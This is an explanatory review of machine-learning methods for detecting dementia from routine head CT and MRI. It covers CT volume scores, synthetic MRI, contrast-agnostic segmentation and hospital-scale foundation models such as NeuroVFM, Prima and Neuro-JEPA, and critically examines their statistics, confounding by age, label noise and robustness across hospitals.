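1. Commercial software measures 14 fluid spaces on the CT, including the temporal horns and the gaps around each lobe. Since CT shows fluid well, this choice avoids the faint border between grey and white matter.
2. For each space, the software calculates a W-score: the measured volume minus the volume expected for the person's age and sex, divided by the normal spread. The expected values come from a reference group of 1,200 people.
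3. A random forest combines the 14 scores with one genetic fact, whether the person carries *APOE* ε4, a common variant that raises the risk of Alzheimer's.
4. Two cut-offs divide people into low, intermediate and high risk.
5. In the second stage, only the intermediate group has a blood test for p-tau217, a form of the tau protein that rises when amyloid is present.

With cut-offs set for 95% sensitivity and 95% specificity, 95.8% of the low-risk group had a negative PET scan and 98.4% of the high-risk group had a positive one. Only 28.2% of participants needed the blood test. The AUC was 0.81 for the first stage alone and 0.96 for the whole procedure. With MRI, the same procedure had AUCs of 0.81 and 0.95.

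These results do not fit together well. If the scores in both groups were normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC of 0.81 would put about 61% of people between the two cut-offs, and a share of 28% would require an AUC of about 0.93. Yim and colleagues may have calculated the 0.81 from yes-or-no answers, which usually gives a lower figure. They also set the cut-offs on the same people whose results they report. The overall positive predictive value they report, 92.8%, cannot be right as it stands, because it should lie between that of the high-risk group (98.4%) and that of the blood test in the intermediate group (96.9%).

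The finding that CT matched MRI also has limits. Both versions included the *APOE* gene, which predicts amyloid without any scan and so makes their results more alike. The team aligned each CT with the same person's MRI before the analysis, which a hospital could not do if the patient had no MRI. The CTs came from one model of PET-CT scanner, and the study excluded people with large strokes, severe white matter damage or other neurodegenerative diseases. One of the two corresponding authors works for the company that makes the software.

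### Generating an MRI from a CT

A network like those that convert one MRI contrast into another can also learn to turn CT into an artificial T1-weighted MRI, which existing MRI classifiers could then process. But it can't recover information that the CT did not record. Where several different MRIs would fit the same CT, a network trained on paired scans learns to produce something close to their average.

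For the hippocampus, that average would hide disease. Suppose healthy people's hippocampi average 5.0 cubic centimetres with a standard deviation of 0.5, and measuring the volume from CT has an error of the same size. The best estimate is then halfway between the CT measurement and the average. A patient whose hippocampus measures 4.0 would get an artificial MRI showing about 4.5, and the image would look as sharp as anyone else's. Including patients in the training set would reduce the bias, but the estimate would still move towards the set's average.

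A less risky approach trains the network to produce an artificial MRI as well as outline the tissues, in the hope that the extra task improves the features it uses for outlining. Fransson and colleagues tried this with 26 patients without brain disease, using 21 for training and 5 for testing. Their dual-energy scanner separates high-energy from low-energy X-rays, so software can calculate how the head would look at any single energy. Low energies increase the contrast between grey and white matter but also the noise. The team used images at 50, 70 and 120 kiloelectronvolts and took the reference outlines from FreeSurfer's analysis of each patient's MRI.

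| Method | Dice, white matter | Dice, grey matter | Average volume error, white matter | Average volume error, grey matter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline network, one energy | 0.81 | 0.75 | 14% | 22% |
| Network that also reconstructs the MRI | 0.81 | 0.75 | 32% | 18% |
| Best network, trained on all three energies | 0.84 | 0.77 | 10% | 25% |
| CTseg, an existing program | 0.79 | 0.70 | 22% | 13% |

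Reconstructing the MRI did not help. A similar network that also received all three energies but reconstructed nothing did slightly better, with Dice scores of 0.83 and 0.76. With only five test patients, none of these small differences is reliable. The team calculated significance from five averages, each leaving out one patient. Because these averages share most of their patients, they vary only a quarter as much as the individual patients' scores, which makes the p-values too small.

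The volume errors matter more for dementia. Even the best grey matter estimate was off by 13% on average, and most methods overestimated the volume of every tissue. That error is about as large as the shrinkage of the hippocampus in mild cognitive impairment, and the hippocampus is harder to outline than grey matter as a whole.

### Segmentation tools that accept any contrast

SynthSeg trains on images of random contrast, so it doesn't need paired CT and MRI scans. It also runs on CT once the values are clipped to 0 to 80 HU. When that range is rescaled to SynthSeg's 0 to 255, the gap between grey and white matter becomes about 25 units and noise of 4 HU becomes about 13. Both are well within the range of SynthSeg's training image generator, as are thick slices, so there is good reason to expect the method to work on CT.

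The synthetic images lack some features of CT. They include smooth variations in brightness like those from an MRI coil, but no dark streaks from beam hardening. Their noise is independent in each voxel before blurring, whereas the texture of CT noise depends on the reconstruction kernel.

The main danger is errors that look plausible. Where a border is invisible in the scan, the network relies on the shapes and positions it learned from its label maps, so it will still draw a hippocampus of ordinary shape. SynthSeg+'s automatic quality check might accept this outline because it examines only the finished outlines, not the scan. Comparing the volumes with those from the same patients' MRIs would reveal the error.

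CTseg, the existing program in the table above, also needs no training on a hospital's own scans. It came within 2 Dice points of the baseline network for white matter and within 5 for grey matter, although that network was trained on scans of 21 patients from the same scanner as the test patients. Its low error for total grey matter makes it look more accurate than it is, because Fransson and colleagues found that it systematically overestimated grey matter and underestimated white matter, so it placed the border between them too deep.

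### Training on CT directly

CT archives are far larger than any set of paired scans. In *3D Foundation AI Model for Generalizable Disease Detection in Head Computed Tomography*, Zhu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained FM-HCT on 361,663 scans, nearly 500 times the number of Gothenburg pairs. FM-HCT is a foundation model, a large network that learns from images without diagnoses before developers adapt it to many tasks.

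During this pretraining, the network learned from two tasks. In one, it learned to fill in hidden parts of a scan from the rest. In the other, two copies of the network received different versions of the same scan, and one copy learned to match the other's output. This encourages features that stay the same when the image is cropped or altered. The network processes the whole head in three dimensions and receives each scan in three brightness windows, so the input captures detail in both brain tissue and bone.

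Zhu and colleagues then trained it on 10 tasks, including haemorrhage and dementia, and compared it with the same kind of network trained from scratch. They used data from their own New York hospital system, NYU Langone, and three external collections:

- NYU Long Island, a hospital in the same system with its own patients.
- RSNA, a public collection of scans that the Radiological Society of North America assembled for a competition on detecting haemorrhage.
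- CQ500, a public set of about 500 scans from centres in New Delhi, which radiologists labelled for haemorrhage and other acute findings.

Pretraining improved results, especially for tasks with few labelled scans. This is expected, because a network that already has useful features needs fewer labelled examples to learn a task. The result is good evidence for pretraining, although a weak baseline would exaggerate the gain, as in the adaptation studies.

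Only one of the three external collections, NYU Long Island, could test dementia detection. RSNA and CQ500 contain findings that a radiologist can see on the scan, and they don't include dementia diagnoses. The paper shows the AUC for dementia only in a chart. The labels came from health records, and although a radiologist checked their quality, nobody can confirm a dementia diagnosis from a CT alone.

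The dementia patients were also much older than the other patients, which could explain much of a good result. If patients with dementia were 80 on average (standard deviation 8) and the others 60 (standard deviation 18), a network that only estimated age from the scan would reach an AUC of nearly 0.85. Ageing widens the fluid spaces, so age is easy to estimate from CT. Doctors already know their patients' ages, so a fair test would compare people of the same age with and without dementia.

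Zhu and colleagues found that FM-HCT's features also separate scans by manufacturer and slice thickness. As with the Parkinson's classifier that kept site information, this doesn't prove that the network uses these differences to make a diagnosis. It could do so if a hospital scanned confused patients mostly in its emergency department and others mostly in an outpatient unit, with different machines and slice thicknesses.

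Radiologists' reports are another source of labels. *Specializing Foundation Models via Mixture of Low-Rank Experts for Comprehensive Head CT* (2026) uses 72,756 head CTs from nine centres, acquired on Siemens, GE and Canon scanners. A language model extracted labels for 75 findings from the reports, including ventricular enlargement and atrophy. Such labels describe the image more directly than a diagnosis code, but they record only what the radiologist chose to mention. A report on a patient with a head injury may not mention mild atrophy, and the network would then learn to treat it as normal.

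### How haemorrhage detectors hold up at new hospitals

Haemorrhage is a useful comparison because CT shows it well. Fresh blood typically measures 50 to 80 HU, which is 12 to 42 HU above grey matter, while grey and white matter differ by 8 HU. A radiologist can also confirm the label by looking at the scan.

*Lightweight deep learning for medical imaging using MobileNetV2-based brain pathology classification* reviews earlier studies in which networks identified the type of haemorrhage with accuracies above 98% for each type. Accuracy can be high for a rare type even when a network misses it, but these studies also had F1 scores of 0.96 to 0.97.

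Networks that detect strokes, or separate normal from abnormal scans, have been around 97% accurate on data like their training data and close to 90% accurate on independent cohorts, so the error rate was roughly three times as high on the independent cohorts, even for problems that CT is meant to find. Many dementia classifiers lose more accuracy than this outside research data, but the drop is still large enough that a hospital should test the software on its own scans before using it.

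Performance also varies with how visible a condition is. Yoo and colleagues adapted a foundation model to detect 16 findings in head injuries and compared its results with expert annotations. The average AUC was 0.861 across findings that included haemorrhage, displacement of the brain to one side, and less frequent conditions such as swelling. A high score on haemorrhage is therefore weak evidence that the same network can detect a subtler condition, especially one as subtle as early dementia.

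### CT in a dementia assessment

Automated CT analysis is best supported for measuring the ventricles and overall brain shrinkage. These measurements could replace a radiologist's visual rating, which varies from reader to reader, and would cost little because the hospital already has the scan. They might also identify people with enlarged ventricles who had a CT for another reason, such as a fall. But about 20% of the Gothenburg participants had a raised Evans' index, and nearly all of them were cognitively normal, so most people flagged this way might not be ill.

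Early disease is much harder to detect. If scores are normally distributed with equal spread, the AUC of 0.73 for prodromal Alzheimer's in Singapore allows a sensitivity and specificity of about 67% each. In a group of 100 people where 20 have the disease, the software would flag 13 of the 20 and 27 of the other 80, so only about one in three flagged people would have the disease. The result would probably be worse among patients with memory complaints.

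CT volumes also can't establish the cause of dementia. Hydrocephalus, Alzheimer's disease and vascular dementia all enlarge the fluid spaces, and the evidence that software can distinguish them on CT is weak. Yim and colleagues' results support using CT to decide who needs a blood test for amyloid, but not to replace the test.

CT also cannot replace MRI for patients who receive the antibody drugs that remove amyloid. These drugs can cause swelling and tiny bleeds in the brain. Doctors need MRI scans before and during treatment to look for them, because CT misses most of the bleeds.

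## Pretraining on hospital archives

Developers can train a network on hospital scans from the start, instead of training it on one kind of scan and then using translation or adaptation to make it work on another. A hospital archive already contains the mix of scanners, thick slices, head movement and contrast agent that lowers the accuracy of research-trained classifiers, and a large archive holds millions of images. However, few of its diagnoses have been carefully checked. Self-supervised pretraining avoids this problem because the network learns from the images alone, and developers need labels only for a small classifier added at the end. FM-HCT uses this approach for head CT, and newer models use it for MRI, or for MRI and CT together.

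### Predicting the hidden parts of a scan

In *Health system learning achieves generalist neuroimaging models*, Kondepudi, Rao and colleagues (2025) trained a network called NeuroVFM on two decades of head and neck scans from Michigan Medicine, the University of Michigan's health system. They removed corrupted files but did not select scans by quality or type. This left 566,915 examinations with 5.24 million volumes (3.65 million from MRI and 1.59 million from CT).

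Software resamples every volume to voxels of 1 × 1 × 4 mm and removes the air around the head but keeps the skull. CT scans go in with the brain, subdural and bone windows described earlier. Training then repeats these steps:

1. The software divides the volume into patches of 16 × 16 voxels across four slices, so each patch is a cube about 16 mm on a side.
2. It hides about 85% of the patches. In half of the examples, the visible part lies near the surface of the head and the network has to predict deep structures. In the other half, it is the reverse.
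3. A network called the student turns the visible patches into features.
4. A smaller network, the predictor, receives these features and the positions of the hidden patches, and predicts the features of the hidden patches.
5. A second copy of the student, called the teacher, processes the whole volume. Its features for the hidden patches are the targets.
6. The loss measures the gap between prediction and target. It grows with the square of small errors but only in proportion to large ones, so a few very bad predictions don't dominate.
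7. The optimiser changes the student and the predictor to reduce the loss. The teacher's weights follow slowly: new teacher = *m* × old teacher + (1 − *m*) × student, where *m* is just below 1.

If both networks gave the same output for every patch, the loss would be zero and the features would be useless. Updating the teacher slowly, only through this average, makes that outcome much less likely.

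Predicting features instead of voxels means the network doesn't have to reproduce random noise, but it can still learn scanner differences. The visible patches reveal the scan's contrast and sharpness, which probably helps the network predict the features of the hidden patches, and the loss doesn't reward the network for discarding this information. Training also only flipped the volumes and swapped their axes, without varying brightness or sharpness as ordinary augmentation does. NeuroVFM's features therefore probably contain information about the scanner, although pretraining uses no diagnoses that the network could associate with it.

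### Adding a diagnostic head

The pretrained network does not output diagnoses, so Kondepudi and colleagues froze its weights and trained a small network, or head, to predict them from its features. For training labels, they used a language model, GPT-4.1-mini, to mark which of 74 MRI diagnoses or 82 CT diagnoses each radiologist's report mentioned.

In the version that the team used to locate findings, the head gives every patch a score and a weight for each diagnosis, and the weights for one diagnosis add up to 1. The examination's score for a diagnosis is the sum of weight × score over all patches. For example, if one patch scores 3 with a weight of 0.8 and two others score −1 with weights of 0.1 each, the total is 2.2, which corresponds to a probability of about 90%. Doctors can then see which patch contributed most.

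Kondepudi and colleagues tested NeuroVFM on everyone who had a head or neck scan at Michigan Medicine in the year from June 2023. The test set had more than 21,000 head CTs and 29,000 brain MRIs. The average AUC was 0.927 for the CT diagnoses and 0.925 for the MRI diagnoses, which is strong for unfiltered scans. But neither list of diagnoses includes dementia or Alzheimer's disease. The closest entries are signs a radiologist can see and describe, such as cerebral atrophy and enlarged ventricles.

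The team tested dementia classification separately, on research data. They trained a head on ADNI to separate Alzheimer's patients from cognitively normal people and applied it unchanged to AIBL and OASIS-1, where it also ranked people well. This is an external validation of the head, but an easy one, because the patients in these two cohorts had a Clinical Dementia Rating of at least 1, which excludes the mild cases that caused trouble in OASIS-3. DINOv3, a network pretrained on 1.7 billion ordinary images, did about as well as NeuroVFM on a measure that combines sensitivity and positive predictive value. The test therefore offers little evidence that the classifier transferred because of pretraining on hospital scans.

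NeuroVFM's transfer between MRI and CT is more impressive. For seven diagnoses, a head trained on MRI features and applied to CT had an AUC within 0.05 of one trained on CT, and the same held in the other direction. The seven include enlarged ventricles and a sideways shift of the brain, changes of shape that both types of scan show clearly, so the result may not extend to early shrinkage of the hippocampus.

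### Learning from radiologists' reports

Prima, an earlier model from the same Michigan laboratory, uses reports during pretraining itself. Lyu, Harake and colleagues (2025) trained it on 221,147 MRI examinations from more than 170,000 patients in *Learning neuroimaging models from health system-scale data*. One part of the network summarises each image series, and another combines the series into features for the whole examination. A language model shortens each report to its main findings. The contrastive loss is like the one in HACA3, except that it matches each examination with its own report and treats the other reports in the batch as non-matching examples.

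Shortening the reports is partly meant to prevent shortcuts. A full report often contains protocol details and the radiologist's favourite phrases, which a network could use to match reports to scans without recognising any disease. Other clues remain, because Prima also receives the name that the scanner or radiographer gave each series. A name can show that the patient was given contrast agent, and that decision depends on what the doctor suspected.

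In a one-year test on 29,435 Michigan patients, Prima's average AUC over 52 diagnoses was 0.901 from the MRI alone and about 0.92 when it also received the patient's history and the reason for the scan. On ADNI and OASIS, simple classifiers trained on its features matched or beat published networks trained specifically for dementia. Lyu and colleagues tested these classifiers by cross-validation, so they were trained on other scans from the cohort they were tested on.

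*A frontier machine intelligence for human neuroimaging* (Zhao, Rao and colleagues, 2026) presents Neuro-VL, a model from the Michigan laboratory that answers questions about a scan in ordinary language. The team built it from 961,683 MRI and CT examinations. They pretrained an image network on reports, connected it to a language model with 8 billion parameters and trained the combination on 740,000 questions and answers that GPT-5 models wrote from the reports. Later training added comparisons with earlier scans.

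The main test had 31,975 questions. Some concerned Michigan scans from after July 2025, and the rest came from 24 public datasets covering 21 countries. Averaged over 17 combinations of task and data source, Neuro-VL's accuracy was 15.9 percentage points above that of GPT-5.4, a general model from March 2026, and 23.0 points above NeuroVFM's. The 23.0-point margin exaggerates the difference between the image networks because NeuroVFM can only list findings, and GPT-5.4 had to answer the questions from that list. For datasets with outlined lesions, the team kept only scans whose lesions were larger than the median, which makes the questions easier for every model.

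For a model that accepts questions, the wording of the question is also a new source of shift. On 320 public scans that radiologists had reported as normal, GPT-5.4 avoided describing a serious abnormality 87.7% of the time when the question was neutral, but only 64.1% of the time when the question assumed there was one. Neuro-VL, which was trained on examples that correct false assumptions, stayed at about 96% in both cases. This matters in a memory clinic, where the referral often names the suspected disease.

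### Results at home and elsewhere

*Learning Sparse Latent Predictive Foundation Model for Multimodal Neuroimaging* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes Neuro-JEPA, a model from New York pretrained on 1.55 million T1-weighted, T2-weighted and FLAIR series from 282,693 patients of one large health system. Like NeuroVFM, it predicts hidden patches, but it varies the size of the hidden regions, gives the background little weight in its loss, and uses only some parts of the network to process each patch. The team tested it at NYU Langone, NYU Long Island and Massachusetts General Hospital (MGH), and on 12 public datasets. They count the three hospitals as separate health systems, but NYU Long Island belongs to the same hospital group as NYU Langone.

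| Model | Result in the health system it learned from | Result elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| NeuroVFM | AUC 0.925 for 74 MRI diagnoses and 0.927 for 82 CT diagnoses | Average error of 2.8 years in predicting age on OpenBHB, a public collection |
| Prima | AUC 0.92 for 52 diagnoses, or 0.901 from images alone | Equal to or better than specialised networks on ADNI and OASIS |
| Neuro-JEPA | AUC 5.3–9.5% above three rival models at NYU Langone and 6.7–13.2% above them at NYU Long Island | AUC 1.6–8.5% above the same rivals at MGH and 4.4–6.4% above them on public data |

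For NeuroVFM and Prima, the two columns cover different tasks, so comparing them doesn't measure how much accuracy the models lose at a new hospital. Neuro-JEPA's row uses one measure throughout, its lead over other models, but that lead can stay the same while every model gets worse. The lead was larger in New York than at MGH, where the gains over NeuroVFM were modest. Neuro-JEPA may have had a home advantage in New York, or the tasks may explain the difference, since the New York labels came from health records and the MGH labels from radiology.

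The internal figures for the Michigan models come from later scans in the same health system, so they account for changes over time but not for differences between health systems. A split by date alone can also put a patient's older scans in the training set and newer ones in the test set. Zhao, Rao and colleagues avoided this for Neuro-VL by moving all scans of such patients to the held-out set.

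### Training method and amount of data

Huang, Chen and colleagues argue that the training method matters more than the amount of data, because Neuro-JEPA beat NeuroVFM with less than a third as many scans. The gap is smaller for MRI alone, where Neuro-JEPA had about 42% as many, because 1.59 million of NeuroVFM's 5.24 million volumes are CTs.

The set-up of the comparison also favoured Neuro-JEPA. In the tests on single types of scan, the team retrained all the weights of Neuro-JEPA and two other rivals for each task, but kept NeuroVFM frozen and trained only a head. Retraining all the weights usually helps when there are enough labels, so part of Neuro-JEPA's lead may come from this difference. Age prediction on OpenBHB shows how much the set-up matters. NeuroVFM's average error was about 4.4 years in the New York comparison, against 2.8 for Neuro-JEPA, but Kondepudi and colleagues had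 reported 2.8 years for NeuroVFM on the same collection. The two models are therefore level on their developers' own figures, although the test samples differed.

Neuro-JEPA's own experiments support the argument better. Pretraining on the same scans with an existing video model's settings, without the three changes, gave worse results. But results also improved as the share of the data used for pretraining rose from 10% to 30% to 100%. Kondepudi and colleagues likewise found that NeuroVFM improved with more data. These results indicate that both the method and the amount of data matter, and that a poor method can fail to make good use of a large archive.

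The New York team also trained an ordinary convolutional network from scratch for each task on the public datasets, and Neuro-JEPA was the only pretrained model that beat it on average. For classifying scans in a research cohort with plenty of labels, a pretrained model may offer little gain over a network trained from scratch, so it is worth at least comparing the two.

BrainIAC, a competing model, was pretrained on a smaller scale. It learned from nearly 49,000 brain MRIs and compared best with specialised models when labelled data were scarce, according to Harvard Gazette's *New AI tool predicts brain age, dementia risk, cancer survival* (2026). In its contrastive training, the network receives two randomly altered copies of one scan and learns to give them similar features, while keeping the features of different scans apart. The choice of alterations therefore determines which differences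 the network learns to ignore. Its developers said that learning from unlabelled scans helps with differences in protocol between hospitals, DOTmed reported.

### Features under simulated artefacts

Mielcarz, Klaaby and Mehdipour Ghazi (August 2026) tested that idea directly in *Do 3D Medical Foundation Models See Through MRI Artifacts?* They took scans of 95 people with brain tumours from six centres in Nigeria, each with four types of MRI. They damaged every scan in seven ways, including noise, blur, uneven brightness and the displaced "ghost" copies that periodic movement can cause. Applying each type of damage at five strengths produced 13,300 damaged volumes. They then used five frozen networks to extract features from the clean and damaged scans.

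For each network, the team compared the features with linear centred kernel alignment (CKA). If *X* holds the features of the clean scans, one scan per row, and *Y* those of the damaged ones, both after subtracting the average of each column, then

CKA = ‖*X*ᵀ*Y*‖² / (‖*X*ᵀ*X*‖ × ‖*Y*ᵀ*Y*‖),

where ‖ ‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. A value of 1 means that the scans keep their positions relative to each other, and a value near 0 means that the damage has scrambled them.

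BrainIAC was the most sensitive of the five. Its CKA was low for most types of damage and almost zero for those that act on spatial frequencies. NeuroVFM stayed stable under blur, contrast changes and ghosting but not under spikes, which are isolated faults in the recorded frequencies. 3DINO was the most stable overall. It learned from about 100,000 MRI, CT and PET volumes of many parts of the body, about a fiftieth of NeuroVFM's data, so a large brain archive did not guarantee the most stable features. The five networks also differ in design, training and image preparation, and Mielcarz and colleagues note that the study can't show which of these caused the differences in stability.

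The size of BrainIAC's training set is uncertain. Mielcarz and colleagues list 32,015 scans for its pretraining, so the figure of nearly 49,000 may include scans that its developers used for other purposes.

A classifier can fail even when CKA is high, because CKA subtracts the column averages and so ignores any change that affects all scans equally. If an artefact shifts every scan's features by the same amount, CKA stays at 1, but a head with a fixed cut-off may flag many more people. NeuroVFM shows signs of such a shift. On a two-dimensional map of its features, damaged scans formed separate groups, even for types of damage that left CKA high. The features therefore contain information about the artefact, and a head could use it as a shortcut if patients with one disease move more than others during scans. The study didn't test any diagnoses, so it can't show how often this would happen.

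### Dementia detection from mixed images in Boston

None of these models has yet had a full test on dementia in ordinary patients. The most direct attempt is a separate study at Mass General Brigham, a hospital group in Boston. Leming and Im (2025), in *Differential dementia detection from multimodal brain images in a real‐world dataset*, trained a network on 183,018 images from 11,015 patients of MGH. They tested it on 6,662 patients whose scans came from Brigham and Women's Hospital or from outside the group. The network can use up to 14 images per patient, of any type:

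1. A vision transformer, a network that compares the patches of an image with each other, turns each image into 128 numbers. The patient's sex and ethnicity form further rows, and the software adds the patient's age at the scan.
2. A second network tries to recover the scan type, slice thickness, sequence, age and sex from the 128 numbers. The first network learns to make every image resemble the commonest category, so that the numbers for a CT or PET scan look like those for an MRI.
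3. Another loss pulls images with the same diagnosis together and pushes apart images that share a property such as the scan type.
4. Each training batch contains people with and without the disease from the same age distribution.
5. At test time, the software calculates how far a new image lies from the training images with the same predicted label: (*I* − *μ*)ᵀ*S*⁻¹(*I* − *μ*). Here *I* is the image's 128 numbers, *μ* is the average for that label and *S* describes how the numbers vary together. Images beyond a threshold count as low-confidence.

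On the images that passed this check, AUCs ranged from 0.82 for Pick's disease, a rare dementia, to 0.94 for mild cognitive impairment, with Alzheimer's disease, vascular dementia and Lewy body dementia in between. Results were substantially worse on images that failed it. The AUCs on the images that passed are far better than the "very poor" performance in the Paris archive, and they come from other hospitals. They are the best evidence so far that routine scans can support a dementia classifier.

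However, the age difference between the patient groups makes the figures hard to interpret. In the test data, the average age was 42 in the non-dementia group and 72 in the Alzheimer's disease group. If ages are normally distributed, age alone would separate these two groups with an AUC of about 0.96. The network receives age as an input, so it could achieve a high AUC without using the images.

Leming and Im anticipated this problem and trained a second classifier on age, sex, ethnicity and scan settings, but no images. The image network outperformed it by 0.275 for Lewy body dementia, 0.221 for Pick's disease and 0.154 for vascular dementia. The study does not highlight gains for Alzheimer's disease or mild cognitive impairment.

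The result for Pick's disease implies that the second classifier had an AUC of only about 0.60. This is odd, because the nine test patients with the disease were 70 on average, and age alone should separate them from the whole non-dementia group with an AUC of about 0.95. Either the comparison group was much older than the non-dementia group as a whole, or the second classifier made poor use of age, in which case the gain from the images is overstated.

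The network did much worse with CT or PET alone than with MRI. Leming and Im attribute this partly to the training loss that hides the scan type by making these images resemble MRI. Doctors order PET mostly for people with memory problems, so removing everything that reveals a PET scan can also remove evidence of disease. Results for multiple sclerosis and epilepsy were close to chance. Even with the scan type hidden, the classifier may still detect how many images a patient has. Accuracy rose with the number and variety of images. More images contain more information, but doctors also order more of them when they suspect a serious illness.

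Two numbers in the study's abstract need correcting. It gives 125,493 test images, but that total adds the dementia group's images to those of patients the study excluded. The dementia and non-dementia groups together had 102,473. The abstract also reports data from 1,003 sites, but according to the study's table, these two groups came from at most 694.

### Labels from reports and billing codes

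Leming and Im identified diseases from billing codes, and for the broad dementia group they also accepted any past prescription for a memory drug. At most a third of the 2,734 people in the training group had a specific code for Alzheimer's, vascular dementia, Parkinson's disease or the category that includes Lewy body dementia and mild cognitive impairment. The group's average age was 64, compared with 71 for the Alzheimer's patients, so the broad label probably covers many people without a typical dementia. Leming and Im acknowledge that such codes lack the medical review that clinical use would require.

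Random errors in labels lower the measured AUC as well as the measured accuracy. Suppose a share *a* of the people labelled as ill really are ill, and a share *b* of those labelled as healthy are ill too. If the errors are unrelated to the scan, then

measured AUC = 0.5 + (true AUC − 0.5) × (*a* − *b*).

With *a* = 0.85 and *b* = 0.05, a classifier with a true AUC of 0.90 would appear to have an AUC of 0.82, so hospital tests can make a good classifier look worse than it is.

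Errors that depend on the scan have the opposite effect. GPT-4's labels for Prima agreed with an expert's reading of the reports 94% of the time, but the reports themselves can be wrong or incomplete. As with CT, if radiologists routinely leave out a finding, the network would learn to treat it as normal. The test labels come from the same department's reports, so the test would count this as correct. Testing at a second health system with different reporting habits would reveal the mistake.

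### Whether hospital data solves the shift

*Brain Imaging Foundation Models, Are We There Yet?* (2025) lists robustness among the benefits of foundation models, and NeuroVFM's results partly support this. For most diagnoses, its AUC on each make of scanner and at each field strength stayed within 0.05 of its overall AUC. That margin is wide compared with the improvement of 0.01 to 0.04 that image translation gave in Alzheimer's classification. NeuroVFM's MRI results were also lower at one of the three main Michigan sites.

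Stable results across scanners don't rule out shortcuts either. The Paris archive also contained many scanners and protocols, yet differences in contrast agent use and image quality still inflated the results. Pretraining without diagnoses doesn't prevent this, for the same reason as with NeuroFM. A matched test set would measure the effect.

NeuroVFM, Prima and Neuro-VL all learned from the Michigan archive, so their agreement is not independent evidence. A single archive reflects one region's patients and one group of radiologists. Sidharthan (2026) notes in *Hospital-Trained AI Outperforms GPT-5 At Reading Brain Scans* that NeuroVFM still needs wider validation across health systems, but that other hospitals could adapt the approach. Pretraining NeuroVFM took fewer than 1,000 GPU-hours, or about five days on a machine with eight GPUs. A large hospital could therefore pretrain on its own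 archive, which would remove much of the acquisition shift between training and use. It would still need reliable local diagnoses to train the head and check the result.
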